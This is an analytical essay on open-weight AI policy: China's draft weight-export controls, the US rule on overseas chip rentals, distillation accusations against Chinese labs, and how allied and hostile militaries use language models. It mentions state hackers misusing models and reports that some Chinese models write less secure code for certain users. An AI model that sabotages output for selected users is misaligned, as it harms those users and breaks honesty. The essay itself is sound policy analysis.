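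The draft is a plausible cause of the cyber reductions, since a model that is worse at writing attack code is less likely to fall under a ban. But nobody Ding and Anderson quote from the companies gives the draft as the reason. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, instead warned that models' cyber skills would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Zhipu had also delayed GLM-5.3's weights for safety work in August, two months before the draft. The ARTEX attacks gave every developer another reason for caution, since much of the press coverage was about Chinese models.

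The draft is a weaker explanation for the missing Qwen weights. ChinaTalk points out that it gave developers a reason to release large models quickly, before the rule became final, because published weights would be exempt. Alibaba instead withheld its weights. It may have wanted to avoid a dispute with officials, but it also had a commercial motive, and it had sold Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only as a service.

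Xataka similarly argues that Zhipu is now well enough known to charge for its best model and is using safety as the official justification. Zhipu had already tightened its terms with GLM-5.3, dropping the permissive MIT licence and requiring a security review from providers with more than $10 billion in revenue. However, it still publishes smaller models such as GLM-5.3-Flash on the day of release. Zhipu has both safety and commercial reasons to delay, so the date it releases GLM-5.4's weights will be better evidence of its intentions than its announcement.

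### The American rule on overseas computing

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips, but they could still rent them abroad. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, summarises a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

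On 19 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into force a rule against this practice. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote computing to get around the existing limits on chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is about 750 Nvidia H100s, or 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes.

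The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers access through intermediaries and chips already installed. A data centre in Malaysia that bought its chips legally would need a licence to rent more than a certain number of them to a Chinese laboratory. Operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

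The threshold is low enough to prevent frontier training. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, 750 of them would need a little over two years to perform the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the largest Chinese models. But the same 750 chips could run 75 copies of a finished model such as GLM-5.3, at ten chips a copy. A laboratory could also rent several hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would help it with experiments and post-training but not with one large training run.

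The rule may not survive a legal challenge. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to let it regulate these rentals, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to do so. The rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

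The rule also formally removed the export category for closed model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal came a month after China proposed a control on weights with the same threshold for training operations.

### Distillation and the delayed models

In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI made a similar accusation against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* in July that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture. The other companies have denied the accusations or not commented, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували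 розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting.

Moonshot's denial could be true of the architecture without addressing the training data. At a thousand tokens each, 200 million exchanges would total 200 billion tokens, which is plenty for post-training but far too little for pre-training.

A Reuters story in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, gives some support to those who accuse Chinese labs of distilling American models. Anonymous sources told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had slowed Zhipu and Moonshot. One said Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy. Insiders have little reason to invent a dependence on American models, though they could be blaming foreign obstacles for engineering problems.

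| Model | Earlier expectation | Expectation in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's GLM-5.5, about 3 trillion parameters | November 2026 | Year-end, or the first quarter of 2027 or later |
| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | Early 2027, at the usual six-month interval | Around mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its overseas computing |

GLM-5.5 was already due in November, and the American rule took effect only on the 19th of that month, so the rule cannot have caused the whole delay. The rule could affect Moonshot more, because the company prefers to rent computing power abroad, and a source said capacity inside China could not make up for losing it. Moonshot was looking for suppliers in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers.

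Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the American broadcaster VOA that measures against distillation would mostly affect intermediate releases, while limits on computing would affect the large pre-training runs for flagship models. Zhipu and DeepSeek may adjust more easily because they have been working with Huawei on its Ascend chips. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks switching to domestic chips could make China's AI industry less vulnerable later.

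### Who would lose if the best weights stayed private

Neither government can take back published weights, and China's draft would exempt even Kimi K3, which is above the parameter threshold. A foreign army could keep the models it has downloaded but would lose access to later ones, so it would fall behind gradually. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks when it came out. If no better open-weight model appeared by August 2027, an army still using it would be 18 to 19 months behind. American and European companies would probably publish something better before then, though possibly under licences that forbid military use.

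The PLA would lose much less, because export controls apply only to transfers abroad and Chinese developers could still supply it with closed models. Having to deal with the developer would slow down its hospitals and small contractors, but potential opponents would no longer get the same models.

Other militaries would need Beijing's permission to obtain a controlled model. Beijing could license it to Russia and refuse it to others, which it can't do with a public download. Foreigners could still use the models through an API, but an army that did so would be sending its questions to a Chinese company's servers. The controls would barely affect armies that need only small models, since the vision software on attack drones is far below every threshold.

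Criminals and armed groups could not expect a licence, but many of them rent access to models instead of running their own copies. If only DeepSeek held the weights of its next model, resellers like the one the South Korean bank attacker seems to have used would have to pass every request to DeepSeek. The company could then stop such attackers more easily, by monitoring traffic and closing accounts, if it chose to.

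The American rule affects a different set of users. If it delays GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4, the PLA and all other users will get them later.

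## Whether American open models help allies more than adversaries

If Chinese developers publish fewer strong models, armies outside China will depend more on what American companies release. Americans who favour open release often say that friendly governments would gain the most from it. Kaplan (2025), in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, made the allied half of this case for Meta. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argued that the United States must develop safer open-weight models or cede the field to China. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

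1. American allies lack frontier models of their own.
2. Published American weights give them strong models that they can run at home.
3. Adversaries gain little from the same weights, because they already have equivalents.
4. Allies can turn the weights into military strength at least as well as adversaries can.

American open models do little for adversaries today, mainly because Chinese open models are stronger. For the same reason, the American models are less useful to any ally willing to run a Chinese one.

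### Allies without a frontier laboratory

Most governments, including those of most American allies, can't build a frontier model, as Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* points out. The consensusdrift newsletter post *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of an index of national AI projects, calls France's Mistral the nearest thing to a frontier-class open-weight laboratory outside the United States and China. Six projects in the index used Mistral's models, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. The latest, Poland's PLLuM, dates from February 2025, so European talk of independence in AI did not bring Mistral a stream of new projects.

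Some allies have turned to Chinese weights instead. Rakuten AI 3.0 is built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Its developer launched it in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, and the Japanese government paid for part of it. Another government-funded Japanese model, from Abeja, and Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, are both built on Alibaba's Qwen. These are civilian projects, and a defence ministry would probably be more cautious. But outsiders identified Rakuten's base model only by inspecting its configuration files, so a ministry that buys from a local contractor may not know which country's weights it is running.

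Allies can therefore already run strong models domestically without American help. American weights add most for a military that refuses to use Chinese ones, and it has some reason to refuse. The Manhattan Institute reports that several Chinese models write less secure code for some users than for others, which would be a serious fault in a model that writes software for a foreign army.

Running a model domestically also doesn't make a country independent of the United States. CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) observes that partners' "sovereign" systems still depend on advanced chips and cloud services that the United States supplies or controls. An ally that already has its chips can keep running a downloaded model during a dispute with Washington, but it would struggle to expand its computing capacity.

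### What allied militaries have done

In late 2024 Meta extended its exception for American defence work to the other Five Eyes countries. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that governments could fine-tune Llama on their own secret data, host it at different levels of classification and run it on devices in the field, without sending anything to an outside AI provider. He listed companies that would build the products, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin and EdgeRunner AI. He did not name an allied military that was using Llama, and the one army project he described was an American pilot using AI and augmented reality to speed up routine repairs.

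Meta's extension gave allies permission to use model files they could already download. French and German forces that respected the licence had waited ten months longer than American forces for that permission. By then they could use a capable American model without it, because OpenAI had published gpt-oss a month earlier under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The extension was also incomplete, because Kaplan's list included NATO's institutions but not Poland, Spain or Türkiye. On a literal reading, their armies still needed permission. He said Meta would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government", which gave Washington an informal say over which friendly armies could lawfully use a model that hostile ones were using anyway. Under the standard terms for Llama 4, companies based in the European Union also get no licence, because the models handle images as well as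 text. Kaplan did not explain how a German contractor could use the defence exception without a licence.

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French company, that gives the armed services access to Mistral's models, software and engineers on infrastructure that France controls. The agreement covers Mistral's products generally, and Mistral sells closed models as well as publishing weights, so France may be using models that nobody else can download. France is also paying for support and updates, which don't come with free weights, from a developer subject to French law.

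Singapore, a close American partner though not a treaty ally, also chose Mistral. Its defence ministry and defence research agencies announced in 2025 that they would work with the company to fine-tune models for mission planning and commanders' decisions. Such fine-tuning is easier with access to the weights, but a vendor can supply them privately under contract.

NATO's purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System is a useful comparison because it involved closed commercial software. NATO said it took six months to go from stating its requirements to signing the purchase in March 2025, and that it planned to start using the system within 30 days. NATO described this as one of its fastest acquisitions ever.

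| Buyer or user | Supplier | Date | Stated use | Role of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU bodies | Meta's Llama | September 2025 | Defence and security work; no user named | Essential, with Meta's permission |
| Singapore's defence ministry | Mistral, fine-tuned models | 2025 | Mission planning and command decisions | Helpful, but a contract could replace them |
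| French armed forces | Mistral, general access | January 2026 | General use across the services | Unclear |
| NATO's operational command | Palantir's Maven | March 2025 | Intelligence and planning | None |

Singapore and France, the two clearest cases of an allied or partner military adopting a language model, both relied on a French company. These cases show that the two militaries value models they can host and adapt, but not that the models had to be American or that the developer had to release them publicly.

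### What China would gain

By the marginal-risk test, China's gain from an American release depends on whether the American model is better than the best Chinese one the PLA can get. In July 2026, American open models clearly were not. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best closed American model. The Atlantic Council noted that this score put it fourth among all models, open or closed. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, but advertised it only as the most capable American open-weight model.

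Most advocates of open release want American models to catch up with Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute proposes that the leading laboratories receive legal protection to cooperate against distillation and theft, and in return publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations. It says the models must be good enough to beat the Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and it admits that the range of capability that meets both conditions may be narrow. If the policy worked, Chinese forces would no longer have an equivalent of every American release, so the premise that adversaries gain little from these releases would fail.

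Suppose the best Chinese open-weight model is 6 months behind the frontier, the best American one is 12 months behind, and the PLA has an unpublished Chinese model that is only 4 months behind. An American company then publishes a new open-weight model that is either as good as the Chinese open model or 3 months ahead of it. The table shows how many months closer to the frontier each military moves.

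| Military | Best model before the release | Gain if the new model is 6 months behind | Gain if it is 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally that refuses Chinese models | 12 months behind | 6 months | 9 months |
| Ally that uses Chinese models | 6 months behind | None | 3 months |
| Russia, using Chinese models | 6 months behind | None | 3 months |
| PLA | 4 months behind | None | 1 month |

An American model that only matches the Chinese one helps the cautious ally a great deal and gives adversaries nothing. Making it three months better moves both that ally and Russia forward three months, so the ally's gain relative to Russia is six months in either case. The allied advantage therefore comes from having a trustworthy model as good as the Chinese one. Any improvement beyond that helps hostile armies as much as allies, and allies that already use Qwen get no relative gain.

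The example leaves out what Chinese developers could do with the weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders put their country about two years behind the United States in computing power. A strong American model would save Chinese developers part of the cost of training their own. DeepSeek has already used American weights this way, distilling R1 into a version of Llama 3.3 that a PLA hospital then installed. If the new American limits on overseas computing slow down Chinese laboratories, each American release will be worth more to them. Washington would then be restricting access to chips while encouraging companies to publish the models trained on them.

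### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia, Iran and North Korea can't rely on a domestic laboratory near the frontier, so an American open model helps them only as far as it improves on the best model already published. For now that model is Chinese, and an equally good American one would add little. If American open models pulled ahead, all three countries could gain more than China, because none has a strong unpublished model of its own.

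Russia has the best alternatives to American models of the three. It has its own language models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, and Beijing might license a controlled Chinese model to it. President Putin's order that the security services use only domestic AI may also deter officers from installing an openly American model, though it would be harder to object to a fine-tuned copy under a Russian name. Russia has little computing capacity, but running a model takes less than training one, so a headquarters could still use a large American release.

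Iran is less likely to be able to count on a Chinese licence. Its hackers have used closed American models. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used Gemini more than any other state-backed hackers it tracked. Google could see what they were doing and close their accounts. The hackers would escape that scrutiny if they moved to a downloaded model, but they can already do so with DeepSeek or Qwen. Open language models would help less with Iran's attack drones. As the Russian and Ukrainian drones show, on-board targeting needs good footage and a small vision model, and such vision models have been public for years.

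Small models are especially useful to North Korea, because export controls and poverty make it hard to get many advanced chips. Muse Glimmer, which fits on one graphics card, is probably more useful to a North Korean hacking unit than the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at American companies under false identities. Small open models, several of which Alibaba publishes, can easily write job applications and ordinary code. A small American model that could also build exploits as well as GLM-5.3 does would be a real gain for North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency to raise money.

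Open release also matters more to these countries because American vendors can't lawfully sell to their armed forces. A NATO member can buy an American model or download one, but Iran and North Korea have an American option only if somebody publishes the weights. The premise obscures this difference when it is stated as a general claim about adversaries. It is more plausible for China than for the other three, and it becomes less plausible for all of them if Beijing makes its best models private.

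### Using the weights

Michael Horowitz's theory of how military innovations spread suggests that allies and adversaries with the same model weights will differ in money and organisation. Allies have an advantage in hardware because they can buy Nvidia's chips legally and in quantity, while Russia and North Korea have to smuggle them or rely on weaker ones. This advantage matters little for a single headquarters, since a compressed copy of GLM-5.3 fits on five H100s, but it matters a lot for an army that wants to give hundreds of thousands of staff access to a strong model.

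Allies can also hire companies that have already adapted Llama for American forces, including several on Kaplan's list. Their experience should spare allied armies some early mistakes. Adversaries also have companies that can do this work, as the PLA's contract awards show, but Iran and North Korea have far fewer.

The evidence on speed is less favourable to allies. A PLA hospital announced that it was using an R1 model within nine weeks of the release, whereas the Pentagon needed about seven months to prepare ChatGPT for its own portal. Allied armies with security rules like the Pentagon's may well be just as slow. Ukraine was faster with drone software, but it was under pressure that most allies do not face. Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), an opinion article from Türkiye that favours open weights, concedes that an institution needs substantial expertise to host, secure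 and update a model. Small allied armies may lack that expertise, and access to better weights would not provide it.

The evidence here does not show that adversaries are better at using the models in war. Most of the PLA's visible uses, like most of the American ones, are notices, prototypes and office work. The premise that allies do at least as well is plausible for rich allies with many engineers but unproven for the others.

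### The case from sovereignty

Some advocates of open weights are less concerned with which side gains more than with who can cut off a military's AI. The June 2026 order that required a licence for foreign use of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 strengthened their argument. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied to foreigners anywhere in the world, so a Canadian ministry and a Chinese company both needed a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

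Access to Fable 5 returned after 19 days, but many people abroad remembered the cut-off. The Daily Sabah article, from Türkiye, a NATO ally, argued that access another government can end overnight "cannot be the sole foundation" for defence or public services. A July editorial in the Hindustan Times, *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, made a similar case for India, but accepted that nobody can recall weights or add guardrails to them after release. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quoted policy expert Saif Khan, who expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least on the margin.

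China's draft export controls complicated that preference. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October 2026, examines what the draft means for countries that want control over their own AI and describes it as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. A government that built on Qwen to avoid depending on Washington now has to consider that the next Qwen may not be available. Homeland Security News Wire similarly argues that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, could ration AI resources as well as spread them.

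The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that China's draft order would keep foreign users dependent on Chinese companies by controlling exports of model weights but not API access. The columnist concludes that the United States and China now both want some control over the AI that other countries use.

This is a good argument for allies to keep copies of several published models, whichever country they come from, but a weaker one for relying on American releases. The Manhattan Institute describes those releases as voluntary and one-off, so users can't plan around them. In April 2026, for example, Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model. An ally that had built its systems on Llama kept the old weights but had no stronger successor from Meta until October.

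The sovereignty argument also gives no reason to think that allies gain more than adversaries. Even more than Türkiye, Iran and North Korea want a supply of AI that Washington can't cut off, and a published model gives it to all three.

### Controlled access as the alternative

Washington could instead let allied governments use closed American models under contract and deny everyone else access. Allies would get models at the frontier instead of six months behind it. The developer could watch for misuse and fix faults, and adversaries would gain nothing unless they stole the weights or trained their own models on the closed models' answers, which is called distillation. This is already happening on a small scale. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview when the public couldn't buy it. That was an evaluation, not military use, but it shows that an American company will trust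 an allied government with a restricted model.

The case for controlled access is strongest in cyber operations, where a lead of a few months can matter and a leak would help attackers everywhere. Officials were worried about this general kind of misuse in June. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would exploit advanced models. Publishing such a model would give those services the capability that the order tried to keep from them.

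Allies that rely on controlled access risk having the supplier withdraw it, as happened to every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Washington began to relax the June order, approved American institutions got Mythos 5 back first. DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. An ally could try to negotiate a guarantee, but a later administration might ignore it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a developer can also object, even when the customer is its own government.

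Whether Washington can cut off an ally's access to a closed model depends on where the model runs. If the ally uses it through an API, an order can end the service the same day. If the company installs a copy on the ally's own isolated network, the copy should keep working after an order. Judge Lin similarly found that Anthropic had no backdoor into Claude on American national security systems. The ally would lose updates and support, but users of open weights aren't guaranteed the next version either. An installed closed copy therefore offers nearly the same protection as a download, without also giving the model to adversaries.

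American companies may not agree to such terms. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud, and would presumably not offer a foreign army more than that. But Google sells a version of Gemini for disconnected machines, and NATO agreed in November 2025 to buy Google's disconnected cloud for its joint analysis and training centre. Installing a copy abroad also exports the weights, so the US government could refuse a licence before installation. Each allied network with a copy would also be another place from which spies could steal the model.

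The choice can differ from model to model. Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but does not support releasing dangerous ones openly. Under that approach, American companies would publish models that roughly match Chinese ones at translation, paperwork and work in the field, while allies would get the best exploit-building models only under contract. Boston Global Forum's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) summarises a similar idea from CNAS researchers, who want American AI exports to include open-weight models that have passed an evaluation.

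A model that can find software flaws can often exploit them too. Zhipu set out to make GLM-5.3 better at finding flaws and ended up with a model that could also exploit them. A developer could weaken a model's cyber skills before publishing it, as Tencent did with Hy4, though this would make it somewhat less useful for programming. An ally that used such a model for routine work and a closed model for cyber defence would lose only the closed one if Washington repeated the June order.
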